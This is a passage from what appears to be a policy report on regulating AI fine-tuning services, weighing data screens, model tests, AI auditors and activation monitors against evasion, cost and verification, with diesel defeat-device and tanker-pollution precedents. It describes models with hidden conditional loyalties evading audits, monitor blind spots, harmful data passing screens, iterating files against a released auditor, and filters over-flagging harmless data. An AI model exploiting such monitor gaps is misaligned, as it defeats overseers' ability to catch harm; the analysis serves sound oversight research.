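False alarms add up in the same way. If each check flags 1% of harmless jobs, blocking every job that either check flags stops between 1% and 2% of harmless jobs. Suppose again that 10 of 1,000 jobs are harmful. One check catches four of them and flags about ten harmless jobs, so 29% of its alarms are correct. In the worst case, the second check catches the same four jobs but flags a different ten harmless ones, and the share of correct alarms from the two checks combined falls to 17%.

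A second check should also do better than loosening the first one. In Egler and colleagues' experiment, when only the data was screened, raising the allowed false positive rate from 1% to 5% increased detection from 23.1% to 43.1%. Rule-makers should therefore compare what two checks catch with what one check would catch at the same number of false alarms.

The same experiment gives a rough idea of what separate checks would miss. At a 1% false positive rate, checking the data alone caught 23.1%, and the standard benchmark caught 19.4%. Blocking everything that either check flagged would catch at most 42.5%, if the two never caught the same case, and 38% if their misses were independent. The auditor with all the tools caught 56.2%, with fewer false alarms than two separate checks might produce. The comparison is imperfect because the auditor had tools that neither separate check had, and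 because it depends on the same single false alarm. Still, it fits what the transcripts show, which is that an auditor that reads the data can ask the model questions that are not in any standard test. A rule that has one team screen files and another test models, without sharing what they find, could lose much of this benefit.

How often data screening and model testing miss the same problem depends on the kind of harm. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tuned three sizes of Qwen 2.5 to encourage extreme acts on behalf of a particular politician, but only with certain users. The auditor questioned the models in five ways and found nothing without knowing which politician they favored. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how concerning 100 random rows were from each of several training files. In a file where one row in eight was bad, seven of the 100 rows got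 the highest rating, and five of those were bad.

Lamerton and Roger argue that one such row is enough to start an investigation. But in each of the three files where they mixed a minority of bad rows into ordinary conversations, two harmless rows also got the highest rating, so a clean file might trigger an investigation too. Testing the model would not reliably show whether the suspicion was right. Even when the auditor knew the politician's name, as it might after reading a bad row, no method of questioning revealed the loyalty more than 17% of the time. In such cases, having a person read the flagged rows may be a better second check than another test of the model.

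In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found the reverse for another kind of bias. Data screens caught less than 6% of bad rows, while direct questions to the tuned model raised suspicion in 100% of evaluations, against 30% for a clean model. The questions worked much less well on conditional behavior. The best argument for requiring both checks is that they can miss different jobs. But they can also miss the same job, and other kinds of evidence, such as the comparison of weights in TRACE, might then help if they fail on different jobs.

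### Monitoring during training

A provider can also check for problems during training and stop the job before the customer gets the final model. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that examines a model's activations every ten training steps, without grading any answers.

The monitor tracks seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, the team gave the base model 30 ordinary questions, along with instructions to show either the trait or its opposite, and recorded the activations in one layer. The difference between the average activations under the two kinds of instruction gives a direction for the trait, much like the compliance direction in DataShield.

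At each checkpoint, the monitor runs 115 neutral prompts through the model, averages the activations and measures how far the average has moved along each trait's direction. If h₀ is the average before training, h the average now and d the direction for a trait, the movement is (h − h₀) · d. Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average 3 and 4 before training and 1 and 4 now, and the direction for harmlessness is (0.6, 0.8). The movement is 0.6 × (1 − 3) + 0.8 × (4 − 4) = −1.2, so the model has become less harmless by this measure.

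A statistical model then converts the seven movements into a predicted rate of misaligned answers, and the monitor raises an alarm if the prediction exceeds 6%. The team fitted one such model for each of four open base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using four datasets. It then tested them on three other datasets, in 36 training runs with 468 checkpoints. The team used GPT-4o's grades of the models' answers to determine which checkpoints had a misalignment rate above 6%.

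The monitor missed four of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%), for an AUROC of 0.989. A monitor that used only the training loss, the figure that training is meant to reduce, missed 47.0% of the dangerous checkpoints. One that used seven random directions missed 43.9%, so the choice of traits mattered.

Those numbers are far better than the auditor's, but the task was easier. The misbehavior was broad enough to show up on ordinary questions, and the monitor was fitted on labeled examples of similar training. When the team left all the harmful-advice datasets out of the fitting, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also left out a dataset on extreme sports, it missed 68.0%. Alignment Forecasting had a harder task, since it had to predict many kinds of failure before training, on models it had not seen.

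A provider would care more about false alarms per job than per checkpoint, because each run in the study had 13 checkpoints and one alarm could stop it. The results are reassuring, since all five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous. The 12 runs that stayed safe had none, but that could still be consistent with a false-alarm rate of about 22% per job.

The monitor rarely gives early warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged four before the model crossed the 6% line, 16 at the checkpoint where it crossed, and four later. It is still useful on a service like Tinker, because a check every ten steps could stop a mid-training export of a model that had just become dangerous.

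A provider needs access to the model's activations to use the monitor and must refit it when conditions change. The version fitted to small models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. After the team refitted it, it missed 16.4%. The monitor also missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when training changed all the weights instead of a small added set. Nghiem and colleagues did not test it on reinforcement fine-tuning or hidden backdoors, and neutral prompts are unlikely to contain a backdoor's secret trigger.

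The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and refitting it did not fix this. Customers can tune a model that has already been tuned, so a provider could not rely on the monitor for a second job unless it had caught any problem in the first.

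## Evasion by customers and by providers

The researchers who built hard-to-catch jobs for these experiments lost nothing when a check caught one, but customers and providers have more at stake. A customer may want a harmful model and hide the job's purpose. A provider may want jobs to pass because it earns money from tuned models but not from rejected jobs.

A rule that requires screening the training data is easier for a deceptive customer to evade than one that requires testing the tuned model, because the customer controls all the data being screened. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) both warn that an adversary can make harmful data look harmless. In Anthropic's *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that training data can pass safety screening and still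 make a model misaligned. When the tuned model is tested, the customer hasn't seen the questions, but may still be able to keep harmful behavior from appearing in a standard test.

A provider has little reason to cheat on a rule that only requires it to run a named screening program. A rule that sets a minimum test score for tuned models threatens its income more directly, because the provider may lose a customer each time a model fails. Microsoft doesn't charge for failed jobs, so it also bears the cost of the training. If the provider runs the test itself, it can choose easy questions or adjust the model until it passes.

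| Who evades | Rule on the data | Rule on the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Customer hiding a purpose | Controls everything the screen reads | Has to pass questions it hasn't seen |
| Provider that wants jobs to pass | Complies by running the screen, even if it catches little | Gains by building toward the test |

### Truck engines in the 1990s

Diesel manufacturers have twice built engines to pass a test and pollute on the road. To sell a diesel truck engine in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which in the 1990s meant running a sample engine through a laboratory test. According to Coglianese's essay *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* in The Regulatory Review, the test measured emissions at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaged the results. The limit for nitrogen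 oxides, gases that contribute to smog, was 4.0 grams per horsepower-hour of work.

The EPA alleged that from 1987 to 1998, engine manufacturers used one fuel-injection timing under test conditions and another on the highway, and that their engines emitted two to three times the nitrogen oxide limit on highways. Changing when fuel enters the cylinder can save fuel, but it also raises nitrogen oxides. Manufacturers could use different timings because a computer controlled the injection and the test was the same every time. *United States of America v. Caterpillar, Inc.*, a 2002 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes these allegations.

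The EPA found out partly by luck. One of its engineers, Leo Breton, had invented a device that measured a vehicle's emissions while it was being driven. EPA staff put it on a couple of trucks to collect data for a new regulation, drove them around Virginia, and saw that the emission controls weren't working as expected. At about the same time, an engine manufacturer anonymously sent the agency data on its competitors' engines. This account comes from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group that interviewed officials involved in the case.

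The road device was too imprecise to use in court, so the EPA had the manufacturers bring in engines. It ran them on the official test and on slightly modified versions, and the results were very different. In October 1998 seven manufacturers, with about 95% of the US market, agreed to pay $83.4 million in penalties. The EPA counted 1.3 million engines with the illegal devices. In *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, a summary of their 2017 article *The Law of the Test*, Coglianese and Nash put the excess emissions at more than a million tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to more than 4,100 premature deaths.

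The manufacturers admitted no liability and argued that the regulations had not clearly prohibited their timing strategies. The book *Regulation by Litigation* argues that the EPA used the lawsuit to get emissions cuts it could not get by writing a regulation, while *Taking Enforcement on its Own Terms* defends the suit as ordinary enforcement. The manufacturers' defense raises the question of whether they owed the public low emissions or only a passing test. A rule that set a pass mark for tuned models would raise the same question unless it settled the matter in advance.

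The EPA later resolved this for trucks. It worked with California's regulators to write "not-to-exceed" limits that apply across many combinations of load and speed, and it adopted road testing with portable equipment. The new limits became mandatory with the 2007 model year.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen did much the same with cars. From the 2009 model year, its US diesels carried software that monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's finding that these inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". The car ran a program that kept emissions low during a test, then switched on the road to another that, among other things, recirculated less exhaust gas through the engine.

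The ICCT had commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on the road to learn how well emission controls worked in different markets. Engineers fitted the cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the federal limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

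The researchers published these results in May 2014, and the EPA issued its notice of violation in September 2015. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 vehicles in the United States were affected and that some emitted up to 40 times the limit. A week after the notice, the agency announced that it would screen for such software from then on.

Coglianese and Nash conclude that performance standards are only as effective as the tests behind them, and that regulators have to anticipate evasion and keep looking for it. In their view, the flexibility of these standards "facilitates, if not invites" ways of passing a test that defeat its purpose. They urge policymakers to be less enthusiastic about performance standards but don't reject them. People also evade rules about equipment. According to a news story on the Society of Environmental Journalists' site, an EPA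 report found that owners had disabled the emission controls on more than half a million diesel pickups over a decade. The extra pollution was equivalent to adding 9 million trucks.

### Doing well only on the test

A manufacturer can exploit a gap in a test without building an engine that detects the test. In 1991, after complaints about stalling, General Motors made some Cadillacs burn a richer fuel mixture whenever the heating or air conditioning was on. The official emissions test was run with both off, so the cars passed. With either on, the cars emitted up to 10 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, against a limit of 3.4. The EPA discovered this while developing new tests, and GM recalled 470,000 cars. According to the ICCT, company records showed that GM's technicians had known about the extra emissions, which made the case that the violation was deliberate.

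California had less success with Toyota, whose cars had a monitor meant to warn drivers of leaking fuel vapor. The monitor worked in the official test but missed the leaks when regulators punched small holes in the vapor systems of state employees' cars and drove them. Toyota argued that the regulation only required the monitor to run under conditions that occur in the test, and California lost the case. The state then rewrote the rule to require a minimum number of checks in real driving. Toyota later settled a federal case about its failure to disclose the monitor's limits, so the duty of disclosure was more effective than the original test.

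A British case from July 2026 shows how much can depend on the definition of cheating. About 1.6 million owners of diesel cars sued manufacturers over roughly 40 alleged defeat devices, about seven of which were said to recognize the test. Cockerill (2026), in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, found both sides' positions extreme. The owners' definition covered even a device that very slightly weakened emission controls for a moment at −10°C, so nearly every car would have had a defeat device. Some manufacturers proposed a definition that would have allowed almost anything as long as the car passed the test.

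Cockerill ruled that a defeat device must sense that a test is under way and be intended to make the emission controls work better during it. According to the High Court's summary of the judgment, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), it wasn't enough to show that the controls worked less well outside the test. Most of the allegations examined at trial failed. In October the court refused the vehicle owners permission to appeal, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026).

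A similar ban on cheating would do little for fine-tuning. A provider could choose convenient test questions without building anything to recognize them, and a tuned model could behave differently in a test without anyone intending it. A limit on failures in use would not require proof of intent but would need some tolerance, because even an honestly tested model will do somewhat worse on some questions than on others.

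### How far the comparison goes

The diesel cases are a good guide to what could happen if a provider had to pass a fixed test whose questions it knew in advance. Like an engine manufacturer, the provider knows its product much better than the regulator does. Its customers may also be happy with a lenient test. Truck owners saved fuel, and a customer who finds refusals annoying has no reason to report a provider whose model refuses less often. In both cases, much of the harm falls on people who were not part of the sale.

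The Volkswagen comparison works less well for deceptive customers. If a customer hides the purpose of a job, the provider is in the EPA's position, trying to find out what someone else has built. Evasion is also harder to expose in models than in cars. Volkswagen put the same software in hundreds of thousands of cars, so road tests of two cars led regulators to the rest. Each tuned model comes from its own training job, so finding a problem in one may reveal little about the next. Outsiders could also obtain a Volkswagen and drive it, while a company's tuned chatbot may be available only to its staff.

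Other differences help the regulator. A provider can test a tuned model on thousands of new questions overnight, while a road test needs a driver and a car. If a hosted model fails, the provider can withdraw it at once, whereas GM had to recall 470,000 cars.

### When evasion pays

Someone who cares only about money will evade a rule if the expected penalty is less than the gain. If p is the chance of being caught and punished, F the penalty and G the gain, deterrence requires:

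p × F > G

If evasion earns $1 million, the penalty has to exceed $10 million to deter it when the chance of punishment is 10%, but only $2 million when the chance is 50%.

The truck manufacturers' penalty came to about $64 per engine. The EPA later estimated that cutting emissions from 6.0 grams, the level of engines with the devices, to 2.5 grams would add $3,620 to an engine's lifetime fuel bill. It had expected no lasting fuel cost from the part of that cut below 4.0 grams, so the figure roughly measures what the devices saved. The savings went to truck owners but made the engines easier to sell. Suppose the manufacturers captured a tenth of the savings, or $362 per engine. A $64 penalty would not have deterred them even if they had been certain to be caught. The whole settlement cost them more than $1 billion, according to the EPA, or about $770 per engine. That would have deterred them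 only if they had thought the chance of being caught was above 47%.

Volkswagen paid $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties, about $7,300 per car, in addition to the cost of buying cars back. A 5% chance of a penalty that size would outweigh a gain of $362 per car. But a penalty deters only firms that expect it, and in 2009 a manufacturer that looked at the truck settlement might have expected to pay $64 per car.

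#### Anonymous customers

Deterrence largely fails for customers the provider cannot identify, because the provider can flag a harmful job without learning who submitted it. Suppose a check flags half of harmful jobs and the authorities can trace the customer in one of every 50 flagged cases. Then p, the chance of a penalty, is 1%, and the penalty has to be more than 100 times the gain to deter customers. In practice, the only penalty may be a closed account. If a new account costs $20, closing the old one won't deter a customer who expects to gain $1,000, even if detection is certain.

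An anonymous customer can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of getting through, a customer who tried five times would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a check that catches one file will probably catch a similar one. But a provider that can't tell who is behind an account can't count that customer's attempts.

#### Named providers

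A known provider with revenue and other customers can pay a large penalty, and a regulator can threaten its right to sell the service. A similar threat helped get the truck manufacturers to settle, since losing their certificates would have shut down their assembly lines. But the threat had limits. The manufacturers said they couldn't remove the devices at once without making their new engines unmarketable, and the settlement let them keep selling the old engines until October 2002.

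Because providers handle many jobs, even light sampling can give a regulator a good chance of catching a careless provider. Suppose a provider lets 100 harmful jobs through in a year, and a regulator retests a random 1% of all jobs with a test that catches half of the harmful ones. Each harmful job has a 0.5% chance of being caught, the same chance a customer with only one such job would face. The chance of catching at least one of the provider's 100 is 1 − 0.995^100, or 39%. If carelessness saves the provider $2 million a year, a penalty of a little over $5 million is enough to deter it.

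However, at current detection rates even an honest provider will miss many harmful models, so finding one doesn't prove evasion. A regulator could penalize providers that miss far more than others with similar customers, or those that neglected their own checks. Penalizing every miss would be simpler, but it might lead providers to turn away customers such as the bank whose data is full of fraud cases. *Surgery* (2026), a paper on defending models against harmful fine-tuning, already places full responsibility for safety on the provider hosting the model, and warns of legal liability if the provider fails.

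### Making evasion harder

Unannounced tests and changing questions work mainly against providers. In the truck case, slight changes to the test revealed engines built to pass the original. For models, a regulator could compare results on standard questions with results on new ones about the same subjects. If a model fails 3 of 330 standard prompts and 26 of 330 new ones, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. If it fails 13 and 20, the difference could easily be chance, so detecting small gaps would take much longer tests. New questions are less useful against a customer, whose model may misbehave only on a subject that neither set includes.

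Providers could reasonably complain that they can't prepare for a secret test, much as the truck manufacturers complained of unclear rules. A compromise based on the not-to-exceed limits would be for the regulator to publish the subjects and the acceptable failure rate but keep the questions secret. It could repeat some questions each year to keep scores comparable. It would also help to make providers disclose any filter or setting that they used in the test but not in the released model. US rules for truck engines, in the eCFR, similarly require manufacturers to explain their software and design strategies for operation both during and outside the test.

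Identity checks work mainly against evasion by customers. If the authorities could trace 80% of flagged customers instead of 2%, p in the earlier example would rise from 1% to 40%, and a penalty above 2.5 times the gain would be enough to deter evasion. The provider could also count a customer's failed attempts and investigate after the second or third. But a determined evader may use a front company, and honest customers would have to hand over documents and wait for approval. It makes more sense to ask for proof of identity only from customers who want to download the weights or whose jobs a check has flagged. These measures don't help with careless customers, who aren't hiding their purpose.

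Monitoring tuned models in use is the closest equivalent to road testing vehicles, and it can catch evasion by both customers and providers. The EPA now has an in-use testing program for heavy diesel trucks under real driving conditions. For cars, a history by the ICCT suggests that such testing can help. In the first 10 to 15 years after the 1970 Clean Air Act, the EPA recalled about a third of the cars and light trucks produced each year. By the 1990s it was recalling 5% to 10%. The ICCT attributes the decline to better technology as well as better enforcement, so it is unclear how much testing contributed.

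The main advantage of monitoring a hosted model is the amount of traffic. A test of 330 conversations would probably miss the calculator hacking that OpenAI measured, but a million conversations would contain about 352 cases. A monitor that caught half of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless conversations would raise 176 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. That is too many false alarms for automatic blocking, but if the correct ones mostly came from one customer's model, the provider would have a good reason to test it again. Monitoring intrudes on privacy, detects harm only after it has begun, and ends when the customer downloads the weights. A provider that wants jobs to pass may also not look very hard for problems.

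### Moving to open-weight models

A customer who can't get a harmful fine-tuning job past a provider can download an open-weight model and tune it on private hardware, where nobody checks the data or the result. Critics could argue that if most evaders do this, a rule for fine-tuning services mainly burdens honest customers.

One reply is that some evaders will give up, because running a training job themselves takes skill, hardware and time that a service would have saved them. Suppose a check stops 50 deliberately harmful jobs, and 40 of the customers behind them move to open-weight models and do 70% as much harm there. The check then prevents as much harm as stopping 22 jobs outright. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If all 50 customers moved and did as much harm as before, the check would prevent no harm from deliberate evaders.

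Defenders of the rule can also argue that customers who leave to evade it have to settle for a weaker model. This argument would be more convincing if providers let customers tune their newest models. The closed models now available for tuning are rarely their makers' best, and a good open-weight model may be an adequate substitute for them.

The objection that customers will leave to evade checks hardly applies to those who do harm by accident. A company that wants a safe chatbot has no reason to leave a service that warns it when ordinary data has weakened the model's refusals, and it can prevent the harm by fixing the problem. False alarms, however, could drive honest customers to open-weight models that nobody tests.

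Regulators can also reach some evaders through the companies that serve them. When truck owners began removing emission controls, federal enforcement generally focused on the companies that made and sold the defeat devices rather than on inspecting every pickup. The EPA (2021) reported more than 70 resolved civil cases covering over a million devices. Services that tune open-weight models for customers are similarly easy to find, and a rule could cover them whether or not they host the tuned model. It would still miss a person who tunes a downloaded model at home, just as the EPA's approach misses an owner who removes the controls without buying a device.

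## What each check costs

The more a rule adds to customers' bills, delays their jobs or gets them refused, the more customers will leave for open-weight models that nobody checks. Running the checks is cheap for most jobs. False alarms can be a bigger burden, because either a person has to investigate them or a harmless customer goes without a model.

### Computing and delay

Screening rows for harmful text costs very little. Microsoft charges $0.38 per 1,000 text records, according to a pricing guide from the software company Turbo360. A record holds up to 1,000 characters, so a 7,500-character text counts as eight records. Screening 1,000 short rows would cost $0.38, and 10,000 rows of 7,500 characters each would cost about $30. A provider that runs its own screen presumably pays less.

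An AI auditor that reads some of the data and questions the model isn't much more expensive. Egler and colleagues paid about $1 for their basic audit, which took about 24 turns over several minutes. Their fine-tuning jobs cost $120 on average. The basic audit caught 20.3% of harmful cases at a 1% false positive rate. Their best detection rate, 56.2%, required a more expensive audit. The team says only that audits with more tools cost more, but the version with ten auditors and a final one would cost at least $11.

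The price of a fixed test depends mainly on its length. Microsoft's *Observability in Foundry Control Plane pricing overview* lists safety evaluations on a separate meter from most other evaluations. In a 2025 support thread started by noirot, a customer complained of paying €23 per million tokens instead of the expected €3, apparently because of such evaluations. The difference gives a rough price of €20 per million tokens, though the charge was for ordinary use of a model. If each prompt and answer together take 500 tokens, a test of 330 prompts would cost €3.30. Testing 13 categories with 330 prompts each would cost about €43, over a third of the price of an average job in the audit study. OpenAI keeps usable checkpoints from the last three passes through the data, and testing all of them could triple the cost.

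When a model fails its test, the training run is also wasted, and a provider that doesn't charge for failed jobs, such as Microsoft, bears the expense. If 100 jobs at $120 each fail after training, the provider gives up $12,000 in fees, although the computing presumably costs less. Screening the data first can prevent some of this waste. At $0.38 per file, the screen pays for itself if, in about every 316 jobs, it stops at least one that would have failed the model test.

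The checks usually add a modest delay. In a job log from OpenAI's service, posted in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, the service validated the files in seven seconds and trained the model in 47 minutes. The safety test then hit an internal error. Its third attempt began 41 minutes after the first, and when that failed too, the customer lost the whole run. In another thread, *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, a customer reported the same fault in three runs on two other base models. A mandatory model test would therefore make every release depend on the testing system working. Customers already face delays for other reasons, though. In *Is the fine tuning servers down again?*, someone replying about a backlog warned that some jobs could take up to 24 hours to start.

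### How many alarms are correct

Suppose a service handles 10,000 jobs a year, of which 10 are harmful, and its auditor performs as well as the best one in the audit study. The auditor catches 56.2% of the 10 harmful jobs, or about six. It flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless ones, or about 100, so about one flagged job in 19 is harmful.

If s is the share of jobs that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is:

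s × d / (s × d + (1 − s) × f)

With these detection and false positive rates, most alarms are correct only if more than about 1.7% of jobs are harmful.

The table shows the results for 10,000 jobs, assuming a human reviewer costs $100 an hour, spends an hour on each alarm and always reaches the right answer.

| Harmful jobs | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct | Review cost per harmful job caught |
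|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 100 | 0.6% | $17,900 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 100 | 5% | $1,900 |
| 100 | 56 | 99 | 36% | $280 |
| 1,000 | 562 | 90 | 86% | $120 |

With 10 harmful jobs, review costs about $10,600 in total, or roughly $1 per submitted job. A provider could pass that on to customers without changing the price of a $120 job much. But the 1% false positive rate is based on a single false alarm. If the true rate were 5%, the provider would have to review about 505 alarms for about $50,500, and only about 1% of them would be correct.

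The cost of resolving an alarm also determines whether a better audit is worth buying. The basic $1 audit would catch about two of the 10 harmful jobs and raise the same 100 false alarms. The version with 11 audits would catch about five, and it raised no false alarms in the experiment. If resolving an alarm costs more than about $350, the 11-audit version costs less per harmful job caught than the basic audit, counting both auditing and review. This comparison assumes that the 11-audit version raises almost no false alarms, which a test on five harmless models cannot establish. A provider could save money by running the extra audits only on jobs that the first audit flags, although Egler and colleagues did not test this.

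No provider appears to publish how many jobs it now runs, or what share of them its checks reject. The best public count is still from April 2024, when OpenAI said that "hundreds of thousands" of models had been trained since the previous August. Microsoft reports customers and tokens for its tuned models, but not jobs. If OpenAI's total was 200,000, a 1% false positive rate would have produced about 2,000 false alarms in under eight months. Reviewing them at an hour each would take about two full-time reviewers. So even a large service could have people review its alarms, provided the rate stayed near 1%.

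### Harmless jobs that fail

Filters that grade single rows can flag a lot of harmless data. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 11% of the rows in the public HelpSteer dataset, including a passage that merely reflected on death and why people fear it. When Egler and colleagues hid a small number of harmful rows among HelpSteer examples, the tool flagged none of those harmful rows. A provider that rejected the file for its flagged rows would have been right by accident, and the customer could have got it past the filter by deleting only harmless text.

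Customers have complained about similar problems on company forums. In *Fine-tuning flagged Moderation Policy customization*, a customer working in healthcare reported that OpenAI's service flagged lines from a training file based on scientific papers, although the company's public moderation tool passed them. Another customer in the thread attributed the flags to harmless details such as a celebrity's name and was considering switching providers. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer found that the public tool flagged almost nothing in a rejected file.

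thomas11, in *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, described a $500 job that OpenAI blocked for "harassment". The customer said the data taught a specialized programming language and contained no negative words. OpenAI's support system replied that it had never charged for the failed job. But the customer still had no model, and later attempts had been stuck at file validation for a week.

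In *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, Cohen (2024) describes trying to train a model on Microsoft's service with conversations that included film and television dialogue. The file failed for violence, and failed again after Cohen removed everything that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged. Cohen complained that Microsoft did not say which rows were the problem.

These accounts don't show how often checks go wrong. Customers whose jobs pass have little reason to post, and the ones who complain may misjudge their own data. Some failures were bugs. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer retrained with the same settings on a dataset that had passed before, and the new model failed. A reply said OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from recurring.

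Changing a check can cost customers money, even if the change is an improvement. A customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* complained of spending time and money on a dataset that was blocked a month later. Providers have to update their screens to catch new attacks, but they could tell customers when a change to the screen, rather than the file, caused a rejection.

Data screening and model testing tend to burden different customers. A data rule can block someone like Ayala, who needed violent examples to train a classifier and whose organization already had permission to change the content filters on its deployed models. A model test would allow that job if the classifier gave no harmful answers. However, a rejected file is usually easier to fix than a rejected model. OpenAI tells customers which categories a model failed and suggests adding training data in those categories, but the customer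 has to guess what to add and then retrain the model.

The two checks can also conflict. The obvious fix for a model that refuses too little is to add examples of harmful requests being refused. One forum user in the thread with the 47-minute training log warned that such examples can make the initial scan reject the file. A provider that runs both checks should therefore make sure its data screen accepts harmful requests when the sample answer refuses them.

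Wrongly refusing a customer can cost the provider much more than an hour of review. Microsoft charges for training, for use and for each hour that a tuned model is deployed, even if nobody uses it. In the thread with the healthcare customer, another user put the hosting fee for a small, older model at $1.70 an hour, or nearly $15,000 a year. If 10 of the 100 wrongly flagged customers would have paid that fee for a year, blocking every flagged job without review would lose the provider about $149,000 in hosting fees. This gives the provider a good reason to pay for review, but also a reason to clear doubtful jobs.

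### Who sees the data

An automated screen run by the provider discloses little, because the provider already has the training file. Microsoft runs its checks in private workspaces for each customer, in the same geography as the customer's other resources, and does not store training data as part of the evaluation. Using an outside auditor discloses more. Egler and colleagues used an Anthropic model to audit models trained on OpenAI's service, and a provider that audited customers' jobs this way would be sending their data to another company.

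Human review is more intrusive, and most of the people it affects have done nothing wrong. In the example with 10 harmful jobs, reviewers would read data from about 106 jobs, 100 of them harmless. Medical, legal and financial files may be especially likely to be flagged because they discuss injuries, crimes and fraud. Customers also need to keep these files confidential more than any others. A reply in the healthcare thread quoted terms that forbid customers from submitting protected health information to OpenAI without signing extra agreements. If a rule sent flagged files to outside reviewers, similar agreements with those reviewers would probably be needed.

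A regulator that only tests tuned models doesn't need the training files, although a model can sometimes reproduce text from them. A regulator that wants to check the data screening has to choose between reading the files, trusting the provider's records, and using techniques that prove a check took place without revealing the data.

### Small providers and small jobs

Screening and auditing fees rise with the number of jobs, so a small provider that buys these services pays about the same per job as a large one. Preparing a test costs nearly the same for every provider, so small providers pay more per job. Suppose a provider employs one specialist at $200,000 a year to write questions, set thresholds and investigate problems. That adds $20 per job at 10,000 jobs a year and $400 per job at 500 jobs a year. The latter is more than three times the average price in the audit study.

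Some methods also need preparation for every base model. TRACE, which compares weights, uses about 12 to 24 reference models per base model. If each reference model cost $120 to train, 24 would cost $2,880. A provider that ran 10,000 jobs on that base model would pay about $0.29 per job, while one that ran 50 would pay about $58.

A small provider also learns less from its own jobs. It would have to check about 300 harmless jobs without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 1%, by the formula for tests with no failures. A provider with 100 customers a year would need about three years, and its base models would probably have changed by then.

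Exempting small providers would avoid these costs but give people who want to evade the checks an obvious place to go. Letting small providers share a test would be better. A regulator or industry group could write the questions and measure the error rates once, then charge each provider by the job.

A $1 audit adds less than 1% to the cost of a $120 job but 20% to a $5 job. Exempting small jobs would be worse, though, because an exemption for jobs under $5 would cover one of the best-known attacks, the $0.20 job that removed GPT-3.5's safeguards in 2023. Paying an extra dollar or two for a very small job seems a tolerable burden for honest customers.

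### When inspection is cheap

Regulators have often preferred rules about equipment because measuring results took too much of their inspectors' time. Having a person paid $100 an hour spend a full day reviewing the data and model from each of 10,000 jobs would cost $8 million. A basic AI audit of every job, with an hour of human review for each alarm, would cost about $20,000. The person might well catch more harmful jobs than the basic audit, which would find two in ten, but few providers would pay 400 times as much.

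Testing every tuned model no longer costs much more than screening every file, which weakens one of the older arguments for design standards. A regulator choosing between the two can therefore give more weight to what each one catches. If a regulator retested 1% of the 10,000 jobs itself, the basic audits would cost $100, and it could expect about one false alarm to review. Its main expense would be staff who can design tests and judge disputed results. Even Anthropic's own audits, including the one that Treutlein and colleagues tested on models that engage in sabotage, still involve people.

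Cheap auditing also helps evaders. Egler and colleagues have released their auditor's code, so a customer could tune an open-weight model on a harmful file, run the audit for about a dollar, and revise the file until it passed. Providers could respond by changing their auditors often and keeping the details private. That would add to the fixed costs, which are hardest on small providers, and honest customers' files that passed one month would more often fail the next.

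## How a regulator can verify that a check was done

Even an inexpensive check does no good if a provider can skip it without anyone noticing. A treaty on oil tankers is a useful precedent because it limited their pollution in two ways, only one of which inspectors could easily verify.

### Oil at sea and tanks on ships

After a delivery, tankers used to fill some of their empty cargo tanks with sea water as ballast and rinse out the others. The water mixed with oil that had stuck to the tanks, about 0.4% of the cargo, or around 400 tons on an average voyage. Captains pumped the oily water overboard before reaching port because that was the cheapest way to get rid of it. Tankers put a million tons or more of oil into the sea this way each year, according to Mitchell (1995), *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*.

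MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, sets three limits on these discharges. A tanker may leave no visible oil within 50 miles of a coast, discharge at most 60 liters per mile farther out, and discharge at most 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity over the whole voyage. For an average tanker, the last limit comes to about 7 tons instead of 400. To catch a violation of the first two limits, someone in a plane or naval vessel has to find the tanker at sea. Inspectors can infer a violation of the voyage limit from suspiciously clean tanks, but only in the oil-exporting countries where tankers arrive empty.

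MARPOL also requires large tankers built after 1982 to have separate ballast tanks and a system that washes the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of sea water. An inspector in any port can see whether a ship has this equipment, and the port can detain a ship that doesn't. Most shipping countries opposed the equipment rules because separate ballast tanks added $5 million to the cost of a tanker, and the discharge limits could in theory protect the sea for less.

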